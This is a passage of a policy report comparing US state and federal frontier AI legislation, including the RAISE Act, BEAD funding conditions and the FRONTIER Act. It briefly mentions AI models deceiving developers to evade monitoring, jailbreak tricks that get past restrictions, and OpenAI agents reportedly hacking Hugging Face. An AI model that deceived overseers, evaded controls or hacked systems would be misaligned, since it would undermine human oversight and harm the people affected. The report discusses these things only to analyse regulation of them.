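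| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of training compute cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

### The case for the rewrite and the case against it

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes Hochul's signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair for the release ban, since developers and courts would have had to decide what risk was "unreasonable" and which safeguards were "appropriate". But the rewrite removed the ban instead of defining those words.

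Hochul's other reason was consistency. She said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). A developer can now prepare much the same framework and model reports for both states. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, and the local industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

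The rewrite did not resolve every industry objection. In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), the trade association NetChoice had asked for a veto partly on free-speech grounds, arguing that making companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm was compelled speech. The final act still requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks, so a company could bring a similar challenge.

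Critics of the rewrite thought matching California would give New Yorkers little they did not already have. In Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, an anonymous source objects that SB 53 was meant as a floor and would "suddenly become the ceiling". California law already required large developers to publish frameworks, and people in every state can read them. The main gain from copying SB 53 would have been that a second Attorney General could punish violations.

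Critics particularly objected to the revenue test because it spares well-funded start-ups with few sales. Under the June version, such a company's spending on compute would have brought it under the main duties. Under the final act, as in California, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer and faces no civil penalty. The final act is broader in one way, because it drops the condition, found in both the June version and SB 1047, that a newly trained model was covered only if its compute cost more than $100 million.

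The rewrite also removed a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources said this "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models that way. The removal may matter less than that suggests, because the June version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. A distilled model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million, but a company with just one $6 million distilled model would have been exempt.

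Some critics attributed the rewrite to political pressure. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just attacked Bores in an advertisement about the bill, and one source thought this had scared Hochul. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions.

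The sponsors still claimed a victory, and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits them with restoring the 72-hour deadline, adding the oversight office, and requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they approach risks.

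### The 72-hour rule

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find good evidence at noon on Monday that a model has deceived them to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it by noon on Thursday, even if confirming what happened will take another month. The developer may amend the report later. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

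The legislators won back the June version's faster reporting deadline, but it applies to fewer events. The June version covered the theft of a model's weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act adopted SB 53's narrower definition, which leaves out thefts that hurt nobody, along with most other near misses. Lapowsky writes that Hochul's proposal required reports only after harm had occurred. That is true of three of the four categories, but the deception category requires only increased risk.

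Members of the public may also submit reports. As in California, the state keeps developers' incident reports confidential and, starting in January 2028, produces a yearly summary without names. It may share reports with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

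### An office paid for by the companies it oversees

The act puts its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can write rules and may consider requiring more disclosure, such as information about what happened after an incident. New York could therefore tighten some reporting duties without new legislation, although the office cannot use a reporting rule to bring back the ban on risky releases. California's law gives its agencies no comparable power.

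Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its contacts and its main owners, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the act sets no safety test for accepting a statement. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. The Attorney General's larger penalties are a stronger reason to comply.

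The department also charges large developers, but not smaller frontier developers, "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act. The act does not specify how to calculate the shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would owe one-hundredth as much as one with $50 billion.

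The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), was still small in late September 2026, when Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration began on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not clearly extend the levy to her unit, so taxpayers may have to pay for it.

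### What the separation does

The RAISE Act provides no computing resources or funding for them. It mentions the Empire AI consortium only to exempt it from all of the act's duties. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that trained a frontier model as a commercial product would not qualify.

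The exemption for Empire AI makes little practical difference today. Suppose Beta's $40 million had bought 1,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take the whole machine about four years. Gamma could be large enough for the exemption to matter, and a publicly funded frontier model would then be exempt from the disclosure rules that apply to a private one.

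The two policies are funded separately, so each can continue if the other fails. Gamma's delay does not postpone incident reporting, and a tight state budget need not weaken the office, since developers pay its costs. If federal authorities overturned the act, as President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws directs them to attempt, the levy would end but Empire AI could keep running. Empire AI is still more vulnerable in one respect, because it needs new money from the state, donors or member universities to buy new machines.

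The levy also makes the office depend on a few companies. They have reason to resist a larger budget, and if one left New York, the others would have to pay more. But they cannot lawfully withhold payment over a decision they dislike, so the office is more independent than an investigator who relies on voluntary credits from a developer.

Because the RAISE Act and Empire AI are separate, researchers who could test developers' disclosures lack some of the access they would need. They may use Empire AI to study published frameworks and openly available models, but the act gives them no access to confidential incident reports or closed models. SUNY's Binghamton campus now has a Center for AI Responsibility and Research, funded by a $30 million gift and $25 million from SUNY. The center could test some of the disclosures, but the act gives it neither funding nor access to developers' models.

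### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois has since adopted the outside audit requirement that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's state disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties a year later.

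Lawyers disagree about whether three similar laws make compliance harder. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The published documents overlap so much that "national standard" fits them better. The audits and incident deadlines still differ, but a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers could avoid these rules by leaving.

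Gounardes has introduced a bill that would require yearly outside AI audits in New York as well. Smith Moses' bill-tracking page, *Require Outside AI Audits*, lists it as still in a Senate committee.

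## Federal funding conditions aimed at state AI laws

While states were writing rules for frontier developers, Republicans in Washington twice tried to use broadband grants to limit those rules. The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a plan to deny some of this money to states that regulated AI. In December President Trump ordered federal agencies to try something similar without new legislation.

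### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real budgetary effect. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that kept regulating AI would lose access to federal money.

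Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. According to Reason, a free-market magazine, the Senate Commerce Committee's text of 5 June added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and barred states that restricted AI from receiving any of it. The committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records the complaint of Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, that the revised text of late June still held the whole $42 billion "hostage". Divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the programme, $500 million is about $9 million each, and $42.45 billion is about $758 million each. Few states would drop their AI laws for $9 million, which would rent only about 4 per cent of the computing needed for a training run of 10^26 operations.

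Some Republicans also objected because they valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to endanger popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported. Texas itself enacted an AI law less than three weeks after Cruz's office had warned against "EU-style regulation", according to aggregoctt's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years, then abandoned the deal. She told MeriTalk that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed its own online protections for children and privacy.

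On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the provision, including the $500 million. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin makes opposition to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal had collapsed, and Blackburn proposed a bill in March 2026 that would preempt conflicting state laws.

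### The executive order of December 2025

Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected to December 2025 headlines saying that Trump had blocked state AI laws, arguing that an executive order cannot do that. A president can, however, direct federal agencies to pressure states. Trump's order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.

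The order suggests two main legal arguments, and both are difficult to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. One is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. SB 53 also affects companies outside California but does not favour local ones. The other argument is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but no federal regulation covers safety disclosure by frontier developers.

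The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. NetChoice raised the same free-speech objection to the RAISE Act. Other agencies would use the list to identify states to sue or deny money, but the list itself would not invalidate any law.

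By the same date, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had to make listed states ineligible for "non-deployment funds" as far as federal law allows. This is the money left after states pay to build networks. The administration had told states to choose the cheapest technology, and about $21 billion remained, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could qualify by promising not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

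The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce list. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, but the FCC regulates communications networks, and it is doubtful that Congress gave it authority over AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must separately explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. That has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither regulates the content of a model's answers.

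Finally, the order directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would exempt state laws on AI computing and data centres, apart from general permitting reforms. Such a bill could override SB 53's disclosure duties but leave its plan for CalCompute intact.

### Limits on funding conditions

The Constitution's spending clause lets Congress attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required conditions to be unambiguous and related to the grant's purpose. They also may not induce states to violate the Constitution or apply financial pressure that amounts to compulsion.

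States would have trouble proving compulsion here. The Court accepted a funding condition that put less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget at risk. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled against a threat to withdraw all of a state's Medicaid funding, worth over 10 per cent of its budget. California's original BEAD allocation was $1.86 billion, and it has accepted about $1.4 billion for construction. The remaining $0.4 billion or so is less than 0.2 per cent of a state budget that exceeds $300 billion a year.

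States have a better argument that the administration needed authority from Congress to set the condition, because the spending power belongs to Congress. At a House hearing described in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, said Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2018, when it ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress. The administration can reply that the BEAD statute lets NTIA approve additional uses for the money, but that power does not obviously extend to excluding states over their AI laws.

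The condition may also be too loosely related to the grant's purpose. To address this objection, the order requires NTIA to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI services that depend on fast networks. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told the hearing that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". That may be true of AI services in general, but requiring developers to report safety incidents does not make it harder to lay cable in a rural county.

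Cruz's proposal had a stronger legal basis because Congress itself would have set the condition. If the condition had applied only to the new $500 million, it would also have been fairly closely related to the money's purpose, which was to fund AI infrastructure.

### Enforcement in 2026

Most of the order's deadlines passed without result. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department and the FTC had missed theirs. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the free-market legal foundation WLF (2026), reported that this was still the case on 22 June.

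| Part of the order | Deadline | Position by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | 11 March | Not published |
| Condition on leftover broadband funds | 11 March | "No final decision", according to Roth |
| FTC statement on deception | 11 March | Not published |
| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |

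By then, the department had not listed any state AI laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In February, House Republicans Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York had asked it to name the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The law firm Baker Botts considered SB 53 another possible target.

The Justice Department's first court case concerned a different kind of law. Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order mentions, required companies to take care that AI used in important decisions did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the department joined the suit on 24 April. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the state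 had repealed the law by July.

The Colorado case was a victory for the administration, but it is weak evidence of how a disclosure law would fare. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups. That argument does not apply to a duty to publish a safety framework. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce. In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Neither case tested SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

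The department would probably want a company as co-plaintiff if it challenged those two laws. Jung points out that it relied on xAI in Colorado and would have more difficulty suing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to join because both supported the RAISE Act.

There was also no sign by mid-June that the administration had withheld money from a state over its AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). NTIA had not approved Illinois's broadband plan when Governor Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July, but it had approved every state's plan, including Illinois's, by the end of August.

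The leftover $21 billion stayed largely frozen for every state, whatever its AI laws. In September NTIA opened a new construction round for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to later guidance. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that this guidance was "not coming soon". At the end of the month, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, had signed a letter asking for the guidance.

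BEAD's conditions on internet regulation show how a stricter approach might work. Under terms the administration revised in late 2025, states that take construction money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules (which require equal treatment of websites and apps) and rules that affect broadband prices. California was the last state to accept its grant, in November 2026. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state took the $1.4 billion, enough to connect 270,000 people, but disputed the conditions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimates that complying could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040. If the dispute goes to court, the ruling could indicate whether a condition about AI would survive a legal challenge.

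The threat of losing money has not stopped states from legislating. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), though it suggests that federal pressure may have reduced that number. Axios reported that the White House also applied pressure informally, by contacting legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills it disliked. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously, with Republican support.

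### Federal help for data centres

The administration threatened states' grants while making it easier to build AI infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised faster permits, federal land for AI facilities and more energy from oil, gas and nuclear power, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). It also told agencies in the plan to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' computers and data for AI research in science.

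The federal government also gave developers legal help. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's $20 billion data centre in Mississippi (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, 2026).

This help goes largely to big companies, including several that state disclosure laws regulate. The funding threat fell on states and on the rural residents Congress had intended the broadband money for. A household in northern California has no influence over whether OpenAI files incident reports, but it could lose a broadband subsidy because the state requires them.

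### One national market or state protection

The administration argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with foreign adversaries. Trump has also called state-by-state regulation too risky in the competition with China.

The argument about start-ups is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place their heaviest duties only on large developers. The two laws are also too similar to form much of a patchwork, though California's November proposals could change that. The China argument depends on how much disclosure slows developers, and the order contains no estimate of that.

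Opponents reply that preemption without a federal standard would leave nothing to replace the state laws. Cantwell said after the Senate vote that the country "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" (quoted in Neenan, 2025). The objection is about timing as much as states' rights, since Blackburn, for one, accepts that federal law should override state law once Congress has written adequate protections.

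Jung, who favours federal preemption, also doubts that the executive branch can achieve it alone, because lawsuits challenge one statute at a time. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Three months later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state regulation of AI model development for three years. Congress can do that under its power over interstate commerce, without offering or withholding money.

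## The Great American AI Act and the bills that followed

In early June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was meant to settle the dispute over state laws by offering something to each camp. Safety groups would get federal disclosure rules, outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. Researchers and start-ups would get a national computing programme. Developers would get three years in which no state could regulate how they build models. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the draft or any of the bills that followed it.

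### Disclosure rules, auditors and daily fines

The disclosure rules in section 111 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) closely follow California's SB 53. They keep that law's frameworks, model reports and incident deadlines.

The draft defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. It covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and failure of its risk-mitigation measures, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have to report a spy agency's theft of a leading model, which SB 53 leaves out. The category for failed safeguards is probably too broad. Read literally, it covers every trick that gets a chatbot past one of its restrictions, so the federal office could receive thousands of trivial reports. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), also notes that the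 draft, unlike the state laws, does not cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the delay as one violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential incident reports, and those who did could sue as well.

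However, the draft would impose duties on fewer companies than SB 53 does. It defines a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in annual revenue, whereas SB 53 has no revenue minimum for its lighter duties. A start-up with $3 billion of investment and no sales could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to report to the federal government.

Section 112 adds the outside check that California and New York had dropped from their laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO within a year, and every six months after that, and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would check whether the developer was obeying the law and its own framework.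 It would also judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That judgment is hard to audit. An IVO would have to weigh a small chance of mass death against benefits such as faster drug research, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. Developers would also choose their own IVO, which creates the same risk of leniency as in California's plan. To limit that risk, the draft would require CAISI to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. But it would also shield licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without that shield, small testing groups might stay out of the business, since one claim could bankrupt them. With it, victims would have little recourse against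 a careless auditor.

CAISI could not stop a release. If an IVO concluded that a model's safeguards were inadequate, recommended corrections and reported the problem to CAISI, the developer would face no fine under section 112 for releasing the model anyway. Section 112 does fine developers that fail to hire an IVO, refuse it access, or misreport its findings.

### $100 million for CAISI, no sum for NAIRR

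Section 102 would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million, so its budget could grow nearly sevenfold, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI could also charge fees to IVOs and large frontier developers and spend that money without a new appropriation.

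One clause in section 102 could weaken CAISI. When a company gives CAISI information under CAISI's listed duties, the clause bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. Reviewing audits is one of those duties, so a developer could argue that the bar covers audit reports. The same section also directs CAISI to refer problems from those reports to the Attorney General.

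Section 423 would establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data and training run by the National Science Foundation (NSF). NAIRR already exists as a pilot, and the draft would give it a legal basis, a steering committee and a management office with at least three full-time staff. It would be open to researchers and students at American universities and non-profits, and to those at private companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. These companies could include the $3 billion start-up with no reporting duties.

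The draft authorises no sum for NAIRR. Its funding clause only permits donations of cash, services and property from private companies. NAIRR could also charge users, and federal agencies could choose to contribute resources. The draft includes a free tier, but its size depends on "appropriated funds", which Congress would have to provide separately. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Even the $100 million authorised for CAISI would rent about 3,900 H100 chips for a year at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour.

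Section 423 connects subsidised computing to safety in a way that SB 53 does not. NAIRR would have to reserve "a significant percentage" of its computing for projects on AI safety and security or other topics in the public interest, and give them priority when demand exceeded supply. It would also offer structured access to AI models. University groups could use the computing and the model access to check developers' claims. But the most likely donors of computing are the cloud and AI companies whose models those groups would be testing.

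The draft's other measures to support innovation were inexpensive. The Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run testbeds where laboratories and companies could evaluate AI systems, but users would normally have to reimburse the national laboratories. White House science advisers would list government datasets worth releasing for AI training. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report on federal rules that hinder AI or its infrastructure. The report might lead to deregulation, but the draft itself repealed none of those rules.

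### Three years without state laws on development

Section 121 would stop states from making, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempts general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, and laws that apply once a model is in use. CalCompute would presumably survive, because planning a public computing cluster does not regulate model development.

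Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. The draft would also override California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Small companies and open-source developers would therefore gain something from preemption too.

The timing favoured developers because preemption would have taken effect on enactment, while they would have had up to a year to publish frameworks and hire IVOs. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the state framework duties would have ended that day, and the federal ones might not have begun until 1 January 2028. Companies would probably have kept their existing frameworks online, but for a year no state could have fined them for breaking one.

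Sections 102, 111, 112 and 121 would lapse after three years, in this example on 1 January 2030, leaving time for about four rounds of audits. Trahan's office argued that the expiry date would force Congress to stay involved. It would also give both camps a reason to negotiate, since developers would face state regulation again and safety groups would lose the federal audits. NAIRR had no expiry date.

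### Why the draft met resistance

Opposition came from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same article notes that some activists on the left and right wanted far-reaching state rules. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

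Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative" because of its sweeping preemption. The bill text supports his concern. Section 121 applies to every AI model, while sections 111 and 112 deal only with catastrophic risks from models above 10^26 operations. A state could no longer make the developer of a smaller model document its training data, and in place of such requirements the draft offered only a NIST pilot programme to design a documentation template.

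The draft still gave safety groups more than the state laws did on audits, fines and stolen weights. That made it a reasonable trade for someone who cared only about catastrophic risk and trusted Congress to renew the law, but a poor one for anyone who wanted states to deal with other harms or expected Congress to let the federal duties lapse. Including NAIRR could do little to win over either group of critics, because the draft provided no money for it and neither objection concerned computing.

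### The FRONTIER Act drops the computing

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft on 23 July with the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. A press release on Capitol Releases describes it as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", which the sponsors revised during seven weeks of feedback.

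The FRONTIER Act dropped the computing programme. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, and none covers NAIRR, testbeds or public data. One likely reason is that NSF programmes fall under the House Science Committee, so a bill confined to the Commerce Department has fewer committees to satisfy.

The new bill sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

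| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

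The spending test would extend the heaviest duties to some companies that the June draft exempted from them. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would now need a framework and an audit, but one with $40 million in revenue would need neither, however much it spent. The start-up with no sales would still have to report incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a redacted version of their compliance audits, whereas the June draft kept audit reports confidential.

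The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process, so the bill would also limit informal pressure.

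Preemption became narrower. States could not impose new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on developers of frontier models, but they would keep their other powers over model development. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the clause as overriding new state laws. Trahan's office said the clause targeted laws that states had already enacted, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

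The changes won some support. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases for relying on a competitive market of verifiers instead of fixed rules. But another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Section 113 of the June draft had protected whistleblowers.

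### Containment, a Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, legislators wanted stronger controls. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the act, pressed for new language on containing models and for a September committee session on the bill.

Senators were negotiating a different trade that month. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would override state AI laws in return for giving AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a duty of care) and letting the government block unsafe models. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly discussing a bill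 but were a long way from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the November elections.

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, was also circulating a federal bill, and Politico published it on 16 October. A spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) that the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

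Safety advocates criticised how little power the bill gave the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Requiring court approval first would protect developers from a politically motivated ban, but the FRONTIER Act already offered a hearing and court review after the government issued an order. The difference in timing would matter if a model could cause serious harm within days. The bill also overrode some state laws, though Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

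### The bills of December 2026

By 4 December the leading proposals no longer offered preemption of state laws in exchange for safety rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new measures: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

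The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. It has lost Obernolte as a sponsor, at least for now. He has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan is still talking to him. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on IVOs for testing.

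The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

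| Measure | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws | Public computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | IVOs, every six months | None | Overrides laws on model development for three years | NAIRR, with no sum |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits, plus IVOs for the largest developers | Emergency orders | Overrides rules on frontier transparency, audits and incidents | None |
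| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Yes | Keeps stronger laws | None reported |
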